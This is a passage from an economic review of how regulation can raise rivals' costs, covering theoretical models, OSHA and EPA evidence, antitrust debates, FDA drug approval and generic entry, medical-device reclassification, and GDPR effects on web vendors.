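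Hviid and Olczak argue that rivals can infer from a firm's campaign for the rule that it plans to stay in the market. A firm that intended to leave would have no reason to raise everyone's costs first, so rivals who see it do so should conclude that it will stay and that one of them should leave. This requires them to know who was behind the rule. In an early version of the argument, which Olczak published alone in 2005, two firms choose their output at the same time. If neither can tell whether the other lobbied for the cost or the government acted on its own, raising it is unprofitable. This is a serious limitation, because companies often lobby in private and many rules have several supporters.

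A firm does not need to send a signal if it can commit to its output before its rival does. The economist William Rogerson made this point in 1984, in a short article on why a monopolist might increase fixed costs to keep others out. According to Hviid and Olczak, his entrants take the incumbent's output as given. In the market with a gap of 12, the incumbent makes 6 units, the same as a monopolist would. A newcomer does best by making 3 units, which earns it 9 before its fixed cost. If there is no fixed cost, it enters, and the incumbent earns 18. If a rule imposes a fixed cost of 9 on each firm, the newcomer stays out, and the incumbent earns 27 after paying for the rule.

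The incumbent would accept a cost of up to 18 to keep the rival out. If it had no head start and both firms chose their output at the same time, it would earn 16 with the rival present and would accept a cost of up to 20. A head start makes exclusion easier, but the incumbent gains less from it because it already earns more with the rival present.

The firm that stays need not be the more efficient one. Suppose the incumbent makes each unit for 1.50 and its rival for 0.50. With no fixed cost, the incumbent earns 12.25 and the rival 20.25. If a rule imposes a fixed cost of 20.25 on each firm, the rival can make no profit as long as the incumbent stays. If the rival leaves, the incumbent earns about 12.81 after paying that cost, and the price rises from 5 to 7.25. The incumbent's gain is small and would disappear if its cost disadvantage were slightly larger.

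A higher cost also excludes a rival only if the rival can avoid it by leaving the market or staying out, so a sunk cost will not drive out firms that have already paid it. Hviid and Olczak suggest that established firms facing sunk costs may stay and try to soften competition so that they all remain profitable. They cite an experiment by Durham and colleagues (2004) in which sellers with large fixed costs used their prices to signal that they wanted less competition.

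Finally, the rule reduces competition only if it applies to the firms it would drive out. Suppose it raises the fixed cost to 5.76 for three of the four firms and exempts the fourth. The exempt firm still earns 0.76 and stays, while the other three earn nothing. A company that wants to reduce competition should therefore oppose exemptions for small rivals, but it may accept higher costs for itself. If the fourth firm's fixed cost rises to 5.76 and that firm leaves, each remaining firm gains as long as its own fixed cost stays below 8.24.

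### Uneven compliance and enforcement

Bartel and Thomas's *Predation through Regulation* (a 1985 working paper, published as a journal article in 1987) looked for such gains and losses in American manufacturing from regulation by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency. It distinguished between compliance asymmetries, where the same rule costs some firms more per unit even if inspectors treat all firms alike, and enforcement asymmetries, where inspectors are stricter with some firms than with others.

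The rules burdened non-union plants as well as small ones. Non-union plants often had to make more changes, because unions elsewhere had already bargained for safer conditions. Environmental law set stricter standards for new plants and for plants in regions with cleaner air. Both provisions put the Sunbelt states of the South and West at a disadvantage.

Their data covered manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They measured regulation by OSHA fines, a proxy for the cost of safety rules, and by spending on operating pollution controls. They estimated how regulation affected workers' pay and firms' return on assets, and whether the effects varied with average plant size, union coverage and the share of jobs in the Northeast and Midwest. They included pay because workers, especially union members, might get part of any extra profit as higher wages.

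Regulation was associated with lower pay in industries with small, non-union plants in the Sunbelt, and with higher pay in industries with large, unionized plants in the North. Region mattered most for wages. With plant size and union coverage at their averages, raising the share of an industry's jobs in the North from zero to the highest in the data increased the estimated effect of regulation by 5.4% of average pay. Union coverage mattered most for profits, and the corresponding difference was 12.8% of the average return on assets.

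The evidence on size is weaker. In the simplest profit estimates, plant size made no statistically detectable difference. When the authors allowed the effect of size to level off, they found that larger plants had an advantage, but it was significant only by a loose standard and stopped growing at about 205 employees. At the average plant size of about 111 employees, regulation still reduced profits overall. The authors trust the wage results more, because their profit figures left out several kinds of expense and workers may have taken much of the gain.

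Bartel and Thomas also compared industries with one another. If industries with large plants did better under regulation than industries with small ones, that is consistent with large firms gaining from rules, but it does not show that a large firm took business from a small competitor in the same industry. They did not test whether the rules' benefits to workers and the public exceeded their costs, and they acknowledge that their case for calling the rules predatory is incomplete without such a test.

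Their evidence of uneven enforcement comes from inspection records in the states where OSHA enforced the rules itself. In 1974, an industry with plants 10% larger than another's had about 5% fewer inspections per employee, other things being equal. By 1978 the difference was less than 1%. Some of the 1974 gap may be arithmetic, because one visit to a plant with 20 workers is one inspection per 20 employees, while one visit to a plant with 500 is one per 500, even if the inspector picked both at random. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that OSHA was targeting small plants.

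### Exclusion or efficiency

Several critics accept that a firm can gain when its rivals' costs rise, but doubt that anyone can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Much of this dispute concerns antitrust law and contracts between companies. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed that courts ask whether the conduct of a firm accused of excluding competitors unavoidably and significantly raised their costs and, if so, whether this allowed the firm to raise its own price above the competitive level.

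Krattenmaker and Salop's best-known example is the aluminium producer Alcoa, which allegedly contracted with electric utilities to keep them from supplying its rivals. In *Exclusion and Antitrust*, they point out that Alcoa bought no electricity under these contracts, so it is hard to see what legitimate purpose the contracts served. But the contracts would not have hurt the rivals if they could have bought power elsewhere at the same cost. Customers would also have been protected from higher prices if competition from other aluminium producers, importers or makers of substitutes such as stainless steel had kept the price down.

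In *Exclusion and Efficiency*, Liebeler replied that rivals' costs and market prices often rise for reasons unrelated to market power. An orange grower who builds a fence raises the cost of oranges to anyone who used to take them for free. Ford would save money if it could use General Motors' factories without permission. Property rights exist to exclude people, so in Liebeler's view the test would make all of them suspect. He also argued that courts cannot observe a competitive price, which depends on which rights the law protects. He preferred the existing approach, under which courts weigh any increase in market power against cost savings.

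A fence around one orange grove would pass Krattenmaker and Salop's test, because it gives the grower no power over the price of oranges. The test is harder to apply to patents and trademarks, which can give their owners such power and still be worth having. Krattenmaker and Salop argue that a company claiming cost savings should have to produce credible evidence, because otherwise any firm could escape liability by hiring an economist to invent a justification. They add that a court can often strike out only the clause that excludes rivals and preserve the rest of the contract and its savings.

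Liebeler's objection is stronger when the rule that raises costs is a safety rule. In the earlier example, the price starts at 40, and the rule costs rivals 8 and the dominant firm 2. If the rule also makes the product safer, so that each unit is worth 4 more to its buyer, the price rises to 44, the dominant firm's profit rises to 968, and the rivals' profit falls from 200 to 128. Customers are as well off as before, and they would be better off if they valued the extra safety at more than 4. Whether the rule harms customers therefore depends on how much they value the safety, as well as on the increase in price.

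Boudreaux, in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, attacks a different part of the theory. Krattenmaker and Salop imagine a firm that pays suppliers $50 for each unit they don't sell to a rival. Boudreaux asks why the rival wouldn't offer $51 to keep the first firm out. The first firm would then have to offer $52, and so on until the suppliers had all the profit. He concludes that the theory assumes the advantage it is supposed to explain.

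Krattenmaker and Salop argued that the rivals' payments would raise their costs anyway, and that customers, who bear much of the harm, take no part in the bidding. Boudreaux answers that if every firm ends up paying the same, none has an advantage. This is a good reply for costs per unit, as the dominant firm's fall from 800 to 648 shows. It isn't decisive for fixed costs, because in Hviid and Olczak's model a firm can gain without a cost advantage, provided another firm leaves the market.

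Boudreaux was writing about private contracts, and his objection is weaker against government rules. A rival can outbid another company for oranges or electricity, but it cannot pay to escape a law that applies to everyone. Krattenmaker and Salop concede that firms rarely pay solely to exclude a rival. They say that, apart from Alcoa, the cases mainly involve misuse of government processes, such as petitioning an agency to keep a competitor out. Their remedy of removing only the harmful clause would suit many of these cases too. If a law requires safety tests but exempts products already on sale, legislators can end the exemption and keep the tests.

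## Before-and-after studies of drug approval since 1962

Drug approval is a real requirement similar to the $5 million safety filing, but it costs far more. Economists have studied its effects on competition since the early 1970s. Under the American drug safety law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object to its safety evidence within 60 days.

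Congress tightened drug law in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany, Britain and many other countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The Kefauver-Harris amendments required companies to prove that a drug worked as claimed, not only that it was safe. They also gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Before testing a drug on people, a company had to submit the results of animal tests and a plan for the human trials. A drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not object. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) puts the average review at seven months before 1962 and 27 months from 1967 on.

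### A fixed cost for each drug

Clinical trials cost the same whether 10,000 or 10 million patients later take the drug. According to an estimate that Grabowski and colleagues cite, the cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. Average American sales of a new drug in its first three years rose from about $1.7 million a year for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to about $3.2 million a year for those introduced in 1967–71. Development costs therefore rose from about eight months of early sales to more than three and a half years.

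The cost is fixed for each drug, so a company that develops ten drugs pays for ten sets of trials and gains no advantage merely from having more products. A company does gain if it can spread each drug's cost over more sales, perhaps because it has a large sales force or operates in many countries.

A large company can also withstand failure better. In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but after 1962 fewer than one in ten did. With a one-in-ten success rate, a company with a single drug in trials has a 90% chance of having nothing to sell. For a company with 20 drugs in trials, the chance is about 12% if the drugs succeed or fail independently.

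### Fewer new drugs

Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (active compounds never sold before) in the United States in 1957–61, but only 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) attributed the whole drop to the 1962 amendments. According to Grabowski and colleagues, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs responded to measures of demand such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the new law, and counted the shortfall as the law's effect. This method also counts the effect of anything else that held back new drugs after 1962 as an effect of the law.

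The FDA replied at first that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. Peltzman had tested whether the law mostly kept out drugs that didn't work. He used judgements from hospitals, state welfare agencies' expert panels and the American Medical Association's drug council, and found that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. New drugs' share of sales also fell. Those introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of all prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up 5.5%.

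The agency later argued, more plausibly, that drug companies had depleted their research opportunities. The 1940s and 1950s had produced antibiotics, tranquillizers and drugs for high blood pressure, and scientists poorly understood many of the diseases that still lacked a good treatment. New drugs were becoming rarer in Britain, France and West Germany too.

In 1972 the economist Martin Baily tried to separate the effects of depletion and regulation, using the number of drugs introduced in earlier years to measure how much researchers had already found. He concluded that both mattered. But when Grabowski and colleagues extended his data from 1969 to 1974, the effect of depletion was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Because his measure was unstable, they looked for another country to serve as a control.

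### The comparison with Britain

Britain had an inventive drug industry and high medical standards, and scientific knowledge crossed the Atlantic freely, so depletion should have affected both countries. Their regulations were quite different. In 1963 Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale, as the United States had done since 1938, but it did not require proof of efficacy until 1971.

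Grabowski and colleagues measured research productivity as the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in a country per dollar its industry had spent on research about five years earlier. In the table, each country's productivity in 1966–70 equals 100.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

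Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the amendments caused the remaining twofold drop.

The statistical version is similar. British productivity declined by about 15% a year in the 1960s. Grabowski and colleagues assumed the same yearly decline for the United States after 1960 and estimated how large an additional one-time drop would fit the American figures. Their basic estimate was 0.85 in natural logarithms, which means the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new drug by *e*^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions allowed for longer development times or replaced the one-time drop with the FDA's average review time. The estimated multiples ranged from 1.8 to 2.3.

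Depletion, or something else common to both countries, was therefore real but not enough to explain the American decline. The comparison also helps test the economist Stanley Lebergott's argument that thalidomide had made doctors and companies so cautious that new drugs would have become rarer even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Thalidomide had been on sale in Britain, so British doctors had at least as much reason to be cautious.

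Britain is an imperfect control, though most of the known problems would lead the comparison to understate the American law's effect. Britain's own safety reviews, which began in 1963, may have caused some of its decline. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the amendments may have raised their costs too. Grabowski and colleagues treated the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation, and therefore attributed less of the American decline to the amendments.

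A more serious problem is that the British figures cover only two years before 1962. If 1960–61 was an unusually good time for American laboratories, the comparison overstates the law's effect. Later figures partly ease this concern. After Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by about a quarter.

### Large and small companies after 1962

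*Technical Change and Firm Size* (Vernon and Gusen, 1974) gives evidence that large companies gained on small ones, which a doubling of the cost per drug does not show. It covered 50 companies with about 88% of American drug sales and measured each company's innovation in 1965–70 by the early sales of its new drugs. Among companies of roughly median size and above, one that was 10% larger than another had more than 10% more innovation by this measure. Large companies were also better at developing new drugs in 1955–60, but by a smaller margin.

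Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), followed the industry through the change ("ethical" drugs are prescription drugs).

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of new drugs' early sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

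Part of the fall from 51 companies to 23 is due to the small number of new drugs. If 76 new drugs had been distributed at random among the original 51 companies, only about 40 companies would have received at least one. The doubling of the four largest companies' share of new-drug sales is harder to explain this way. But their share of all drug sales barely changed, so innovation became more concentrated while the market as a whole did not, at least by this measure. The figures end in 1971, too early to show the eventual effect of the change in innovation on the market, because a new drug adds to sales for many years.

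Grabowski and Vernon thought that operating in several countries helped a firm as much as size did. A multinational could sell a drug abroad while the FDA was still reviewing it, earning money and learning how patients responded. The FDA was then unwilling to rely on foreign data, but a multinational could screen drugs in foreign trials and repeat the trials in the United States only for those that did well. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs introduced in Britain had gone on sale in the United States first. In 1972–74, nearly two-thirds of such drugs reached Britain first or had not reached the United States at all.

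Unlike those two studies, *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) used a control country to isolate the effect on companies of different sizes. As in the earlier British comparison, which Thomas had also worked on, it used British productivity trends to remove influences common to both countries. It grouped American companies by research spending. Research productivity collapsed at the smaller companies and fell only moderately at the largest. The largest apparently benefited overall, because they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in productivity.

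That is the pattern in Hviid and Olczak's model of fixed costs. It can be true even if, as the economist David Schwartzman estimated, the pre-tax return on research into new drugs fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced in 1966–72. A company with popular drugs already on sale may earn more from them when fewer new ones arrive to replace them, even if its own new research earns a low return.

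The large companies did not necessarily ask for the law. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill grew out of his investigation of high drug prices, and the industry fought much of it. The amendments also applied the efficacy standard to drugs approved since 1938, including established companies' existing products. The FDA eventually took hundreds of products off the market, many of them combinations of older ingredients.

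### Why the FDA approved large companies' drugs faster

Large companies also got faster approvals once they had finished their trials. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examined 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Earlier studies had left out drugs that the FDA never approved. Including them more than tripled the estimated effect of company size, partly because the FDA never approved about a quarter of the small companies' drugs.

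Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved over 40% of the drugs from companies in the largest sales group and 15% of those from small companies. For a company with average sales of about $2.1 billion a year, growth to $5.8 billion was associated with a review about two months shorter.

Carpenter and colleagues tested several explanations, and familiarity did best. An FDA reviewer can't see directly how carefully a company runs its trials, but can learn this from its previous applications. Approving a dangerous drug would permanently damage the agency's reputation, so reviewers have reason to take longer over a company they don't know. A company with six more previous submissions than another waited about three months less. Familiarity accounted for 30% to 55% of the large companies' advantage, depending partly on how the calculation treated mergers.

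Patients' groups and the press account for another 15% to 20% of large companies' advantage. They push hardest for a drug when a disease has no good treatment, and less once one is available. The FDA took about two months longer to review the tenth drug for a disease than the first, but this difference disappeared after controlling for broad types of disease. Drugs for diseases that the *Washington Post* covered more often won approval faster. Large companies seem to have been better at choosing diseases with well-organized patients. Together with familiarity, this explains up to 70% of their advantage.

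Foreign companies waited about two months less than American ones, and older companies waited longer than younger ones, the opposite of what one would expect if political influence were responsible. Companies that spent more on lobbying got faster approval in some calculations, but the effect disappeared once these included previous submissions. In the fullest versions, it reappeared for only one of several measures of lobbying.

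These tests are useful but not decisive. The lobbying figures came from 1997 and 1998, but Carpenter and colleagues used them for applications dating back to 1979. Many foreign applicants were multinationals with plenty of political experience. The study also covers only drugs that reached the application stage. As Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, the rules or the expectation of delay may have led other companies to abandon their drugs before applying.

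Established companies have an advantage because the agency is familiar with them. A new company has no record with the agency and can build one only by submitting drugs and waiting longer for approval. Reviewers who care only about drug safety can therefore favour established companies without any lobbying.

### Keeping out generic copies

The evidence that companies deliberately raised rivals' costs is much stronger for generics, which other companies can sell once a drug's patents expire. Brand-name companies were already lobbying against generics in the 1970s, as Sharon Oster's 1982 study described. At the start of that decade, most states barred pharmacists from filling a prescription for a brand-name drug with a generic. Supporters of these laws argued that a copy might not work as well as the original. The states had repealed the laws by the mid-1980s.

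The 1962 amendments had created a larger obstacle. A company that wanted to copy a drug first approved after 1962 generally needed its own evidence of safety and efficacy, even though the original maker had already proved both. Doctors learned little from repeated trials, and few drugs were likely to earn a generic producer enough profit to pay for them.

Congress removed most of this cost in 1984 with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act (the Hatch-Waxman Act). A generic producer now has to show that its product contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body at the same rate and in the same amount, usually through a small study in healthy volunteers. In return, makers of new drugs received up to five extra years of patent protection to make up for time lost in trials and review.

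The Congressional Budget Office estimated that before the act, only about a third of the best-selling drugs with expired patents had generic versions. By the late 1990s, nearly all did. Measured in units such as tablets, generics grew from 19% of prescription drugs sold in 1984 to 43% in 1996. The repeal of the state laws and pressure from insurers also contributed. Still, the act is good evidence that duplicate trials had been keeping companies out, and that the government could let them in without giving up its standard for safety and efficacy.

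Brand-name companies kept trying to delay generics after the application became cheaper. Anyone may file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to act, and brand-name companies used these petitions to question the tests behind a generic, often shortly before its approval. A petition costs little to write, and a few months' delay can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars on a popular drug. In 2007, Congress barred the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health, and set a deadline for the agency to respond.

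In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission accused the drug company ViroPharma of making 43 filings with the FDA and bringing three lawsuits to delay generic versions of Vancocin, an antibiotic. The courts dismissed the case because the alleged conduct had ended years before. The law Congress passed in 2007 does not stop companies from filing petitions, and the FDA still needs staff time to answer even weak ones.

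Other companies refused to sell samples of their drugs to generic producers, which need them for comparison with their own versions. A generic producer can normally buy the original drug from a wholesaler, but some dangerous drugs are available only through restricted channels that the manufacturer controls as part of a safety programme. One is thalidomide, which Celgene sold in the United States for a complication of leprosy and later for cancer. The generic producer Mylan sued Celgene in 2014 for refusing to supply samples of thalidomide and a related drug, and the companies settled in 2019. Later that year, Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets a generic producer sue for samples and lets courts fine a company that withholds them without good reason.

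Restricting who can get thalidomide is sensible, but a generic producer that wants the drug for a supervised study and is willing to follow the safety rules poses little of the danger that the restrictions address. This is true even though refusing to sell to that producer can sound responsible. Congress could therefore require the sale of samples to such producers while keeping the restrictions on patients and pharmacies.

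### Small companies that discover drugs

Small companies have become the main source of new drugs, although the studies of the 1960s and 1970s gave reason to expect that they would almost disappear from drug research. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025), small companies originated 43.5% of the new active substances launched worldwide in 2005–09 and 65% of those launched in 2020–24. Excluding drugs launched only in China, the recent figure is 58%. The institute, part of a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers, counts a company as small if it spends less than $200 million a year on research and has revenue below $500 million.

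Van Arnum reports in *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation* that small and medium-sized companies accounted for about 75% of the FDA's 2025 approvals of chemically synthesized drugs. That figure includes medium-sized companies and leaves out most biological drugs, so it does not show a rise from 65%.

Scientific change is a large part of the explanation. Genetic engineering led to the founding of many small biotechnology companies in the 1980s, often by university researchers. Backfisch (2018), in *The Development of Firm Size and Innovativeness in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that small companies' shares of research projects and of new drugs both rose between 1989 and 2010. Their projects also failed more often than those of larger companies. Venture capital and stock market investors can spread this risk over many companies, much as a large drug maker spreads it over many drugs.

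A small company does not have to pay for the whole approval process. It can license its drug to a larger one after early trials for an upfront payment, further payments if the drug passes later stages, and a share of sales. The larger company, already familiar to the FDA, then runs the expensive late trials and deals with the agency. This arrangement helps explain why the IQVIA Institute counted 1,447 small companies with drugs in development and no sales.

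Other small companies apply for FDA approval themselves. They filed the applications for 126 of the 273 new active substances launched in the United States in 2020–24, or 46%, well below their share of discoveries worldwide. Of the 176 small companies that brought a new drug to the American market over the past decade, 69 kept the drug and stayed in business. Another 21 licensed their drugs out, and larger companies bought 58, including Alexion, which AstraZeneca acquired for $39 billion.

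The government has also lowered some of the costs. Since 1992, drug companies have paid a fee with each application to fund the FDA's reviewers. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The FDA waives it for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees, and drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt. These exceptions remove a cost similar to the $5 million filing, but the fee is small compared with the cost of the trials.

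The choice of disease probably matters more. A trial for a rare disease needs fewer patients, and half of the 46 novel drugs listed in the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) were for rare diseases. Nearly three-quarters used at least one of the agency's programmes to speed up the development or review of drugs for serious conditions.

The success of small companies in discovering drugs is consistent with Thomas's finding, since many of those drugs end up with large companies. The cost of approval still reduces what a small company earns if it sells a drug early. If a large company expects to earn $500 million from the drug and the remaining trials will cost $300 million, it will pay at most $200 million for the rights. The price the small company gets depends on how many other companies could afford to run the same trials.

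## Natural experiments with medical-device rules and European data protection

Drug approval changed for every American company at once in 1962, so economists had to use Britain as a comparison. Medical devices allow a closer comparison because the FDA regulates them by type, such as soft contact lenses or ventilator tubing, and has eased the rules for some types while leaving similar ones alone. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these changes between 1980 and 2015 to estimate how approval affects entry, prices and safety. The European Union's 2018 data protection law, by contrast, added rules and raised costs for software companies. It applied so widely that researchers have struggled to find unaffected companies for comparison.

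### How the FDA eased the rules for some devices

The FDA puts each type of device into one of three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally have to submit clinical evidence and wait for approval, which costs them $75 million on average. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs them $24 million on average and delays them by ten months. Makers of Class I devices mostly just register their factories. The cost figures come from a 2010 survey in which 204 companies, most of them young, reported their total spending on dealing with the FDA.

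As evidence about a type of device accumulates, the FDA can move it to a less strictly regulated class. Rogers studied twelve types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a larger group that it moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998. Manufacturers can also petition for a change, but Rogers left petitioned types out of the main analysis because a company may petition when it already has new products. Patents on those types jumped in the year of the announcement.

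A company that has paid for strict approval doesn't always try to make its rivals pay for it too. Centocor won strict approval for a tumour-marker test and then petitioned the FDA to move such tests into a less strictly regulated class. It probably wanted an easier route for its own later tests, though competitors could have used that route too.

The changes that Rogers used were hard to predict. The FDA took about ten years to announce the reclassification of daily-wear soft contact lenses, largely because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications. In 1996 it used a scoring formula, based partly on deaths and injuries, to choose which Class II devices to exempt, and it had not disclosed the formula's cutoff.

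Rogers compared each reclassified device type with similar types that stayed in their class. For daily-wear contact lenses, for example, the comparison was extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III. Other comparisons used types with similar numbers of patents beforehand, or types that the FDA reclassified only later. If patents rose by 15 a year for the reclassified type and by 3 for the comparison types, the estimated effect would be 12. The reclassified and comparison types followed similar trends over the ten years before the changes.

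### More entry, from a very low base

The table gives Rogers's preferred estimates, in yearly averages for each device type.

| | Before | Estimated increase | Increase in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict to moderate rules** | | | |
| Patents | 8.25 | 11.62 | 141 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | 3.00 | 316 |
| Entrants new to the FDA | 0.07 | 0.42 | 600 |
| Entrants from other device types | 0.28 | 1.38 | 493 |
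| **Moderate to minimal rules** | | | |
| Patents | 16.46 | 10.35 | 63 (not significant) |
| New firms patenting | 7.45 | 5.38 | 72 |

The 600% increase in new entrants came from a low base. Before the change, a firm that had never dealt with the FDA entered each of these device types about once every 14 years, compared with about once every two years afterwards. That is roughly five more new firms a year across all twelve types. Established companies expanding from other device types added more than three times as many entries, so the strict route had kept out experienced firms as well as newcomers.

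Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* compares the estimates in an earlier version of the study with these low starting numbers. Percentages calculated from such small numbers are unstable. Rogers's slides for an earlier version show a tenfold increase in entry.

Rogers measured firms' experience with the FDA by how many days of delay they had faced. After a move from strict to moderate rules, the least experienced quarter of firms submitted about 850% more new devices, though from a lower starting level, and the most experienced quarter submitted about 50% more. Among publicly traded firms, those with the fewest assets increased their patenting most.

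Large companies could have produced such a pattern by setting up subsidiaries to limit their legal liability. To check this, Rogers looked at 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after the FDA eased the rules for these implants in 2008. Only one was a subsidiary, and larger companies bought only two over the next 13 years.

For the move from moderate to minimal rules, Rogers had to count new firms that filed patents, because makers generally don't submit Class I devices to the FDA. Some of these firms may never have sold anything. Still, prices fell, which suggests that competition increased. Rogers reports a 32% drop in the price of outpatient procedures that use the devices, but the estimate is in logarithms, so the actual drop is about 27%.

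The price result comes from only 15 device types, with two years of price data before the change. It also depends on how devices are matched to procedures. Rogers used a language model, and when medical coders did the matching instead, the estimated drop was about 13%. Moving devices from strict to moderate rules had no clear effect on prices, but Rogers had price data for only three of the twelve device types involved.

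These results are good evidence that approval costs had been deterring entry, especially by inexperienced firms. They are weaker evidence about concentration, because Rogers did not measure market shares.

### Liability as a substitute for approval

Rogers found no consistent increase in serious adverse events (deaths, hospitalizations and other grave harms) after moves from strict to moderate rules, and found a decline after moves from moderate to minimal rules.

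The first of these findings needs a qualification. In the preferred comparison, reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type, from an average of 0.25, and the increase was statistically significant. People may simply have used more of the devices, but Rogers could not check this because too few device types could be linked to procedure counts.

Rogers attributes the decline after devices moved to Class I, the category with the lightest rules, mainly to lawsuits. In the early 1990s, American courts often dismissed injury claims against a device because the FDA had cleared it. Companies lost this defence when their devices moved to Class I, so they had more reason to prevent injuries.

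The threat of a lawsuit has less effect on a small company, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a $1 million design change would remove a 5% chance of a $50 million judgment. The change saves a large company $2.5 million on average, so it is worth making. A company with $5 million in assets would go bankrupt and lose only that $5 million, so the change saves it at most $250,000 on average.

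The evidence fits this account. After the FDA lifted the moderate rules, the largest firms became over 150% more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety, while small firms responded less. Serious events also fell less at small firms. In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 other device types from Class II to Class I. The makers of most of these devices had already lost their protection from lawsuits, and Rogers found no change in the devices' safety.

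But the Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits in 1996, just as the first group moved to Class I. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore be due to the court's decision, which would have exposed those companies to lawsuits even if they had stayed in Class II.

Fiedler pointed to a problem with the injury data. Before the move to Class I, the FDA received an average of 0.14 hospitalization reports a year for each device type. The estimated reduction is 1.77 a year, more than twelve times that average. The estimate can be this large only because reports for the comparison devices rose sharply. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first large group of changes, so differences in reporting could be mistaken for differences in safety.

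Rogers partly answers this by showing that serious events also fell in reports from sources other than manufacturers, such as hospitals. Recalls of the reclassified devices fell too, by about half, although the gap opened only about seven years after the change. The decline in injuries is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

Relying on lawsuits removes a large fixed cost for small firms but weakens their incentive to make safe products. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to charge more for dangerous products and to set conditions on how companies make and maintain them. If premiums rose with sales, they would be a variable cost and burden a small firm less than a $24 million review does.

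### Why the results do not carry over to new devices

The age of a device also matters because testing before sale reveals more when a device is new and nobody knows all the ways it can fail. Decades later, manufacturers know most of the dangers and can write standards to prevent them. Rogers estimated that reclassification was no longer followed by a rise in the share of reported events that were serious once a device had been in use for about 30 years, for moves from strict to moderate rules, or 63 years, for moves from moderate to minimal ones. These ages are rough estimates at best because they come from lines fitted to widely varying results for individual devices.

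The FDA chose devices it considered safe enough for a lighter class. Fiedler doubts that the results for the strictest class apply to the devices that stayed in it, because the ones the agency moved were so different. Even for the lighter classes, Fiedler asks why the FDA had originally classified these devices differently from supposedly similar ones. The study shows what happened when regulators eased rules for established products, but offers little guidance on exempting a new and dangerous one.

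In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first company to seek FDA approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. Stern estimated that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, as one would expect if they find the delay harder to afford. In an early version of the study, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among companies that went first.

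The first firm to enter bears this cost and its later rivals avoid it, so it does not protect an incumbent. But if small firms seldom go first, large ones get more chances to establish themselves in new markets. The length of the review had little to do with how novel the technology was. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA published guidelines on what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate it. An agency can therefore reduce the cost of entry by telling companies what it requires, without lowering its safety standard.

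### Websites and their suppliers under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after its passage. Companies must limit the personal data they process, keep it secure, and let people see, correct and erase it. Regulators also expect websites to get users' consent before tracking them for advertising. The law covers any company that targets EU residents, wherever it is based. The maximum fine is 4% of annual worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so among companies with revenue below €500 million, smaller ones face a larger maximum fine relative to their revenue.

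Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that provide websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites from a French internet address, first in the two days before the law took effect and then repeatedly until December. Within about a week, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%.

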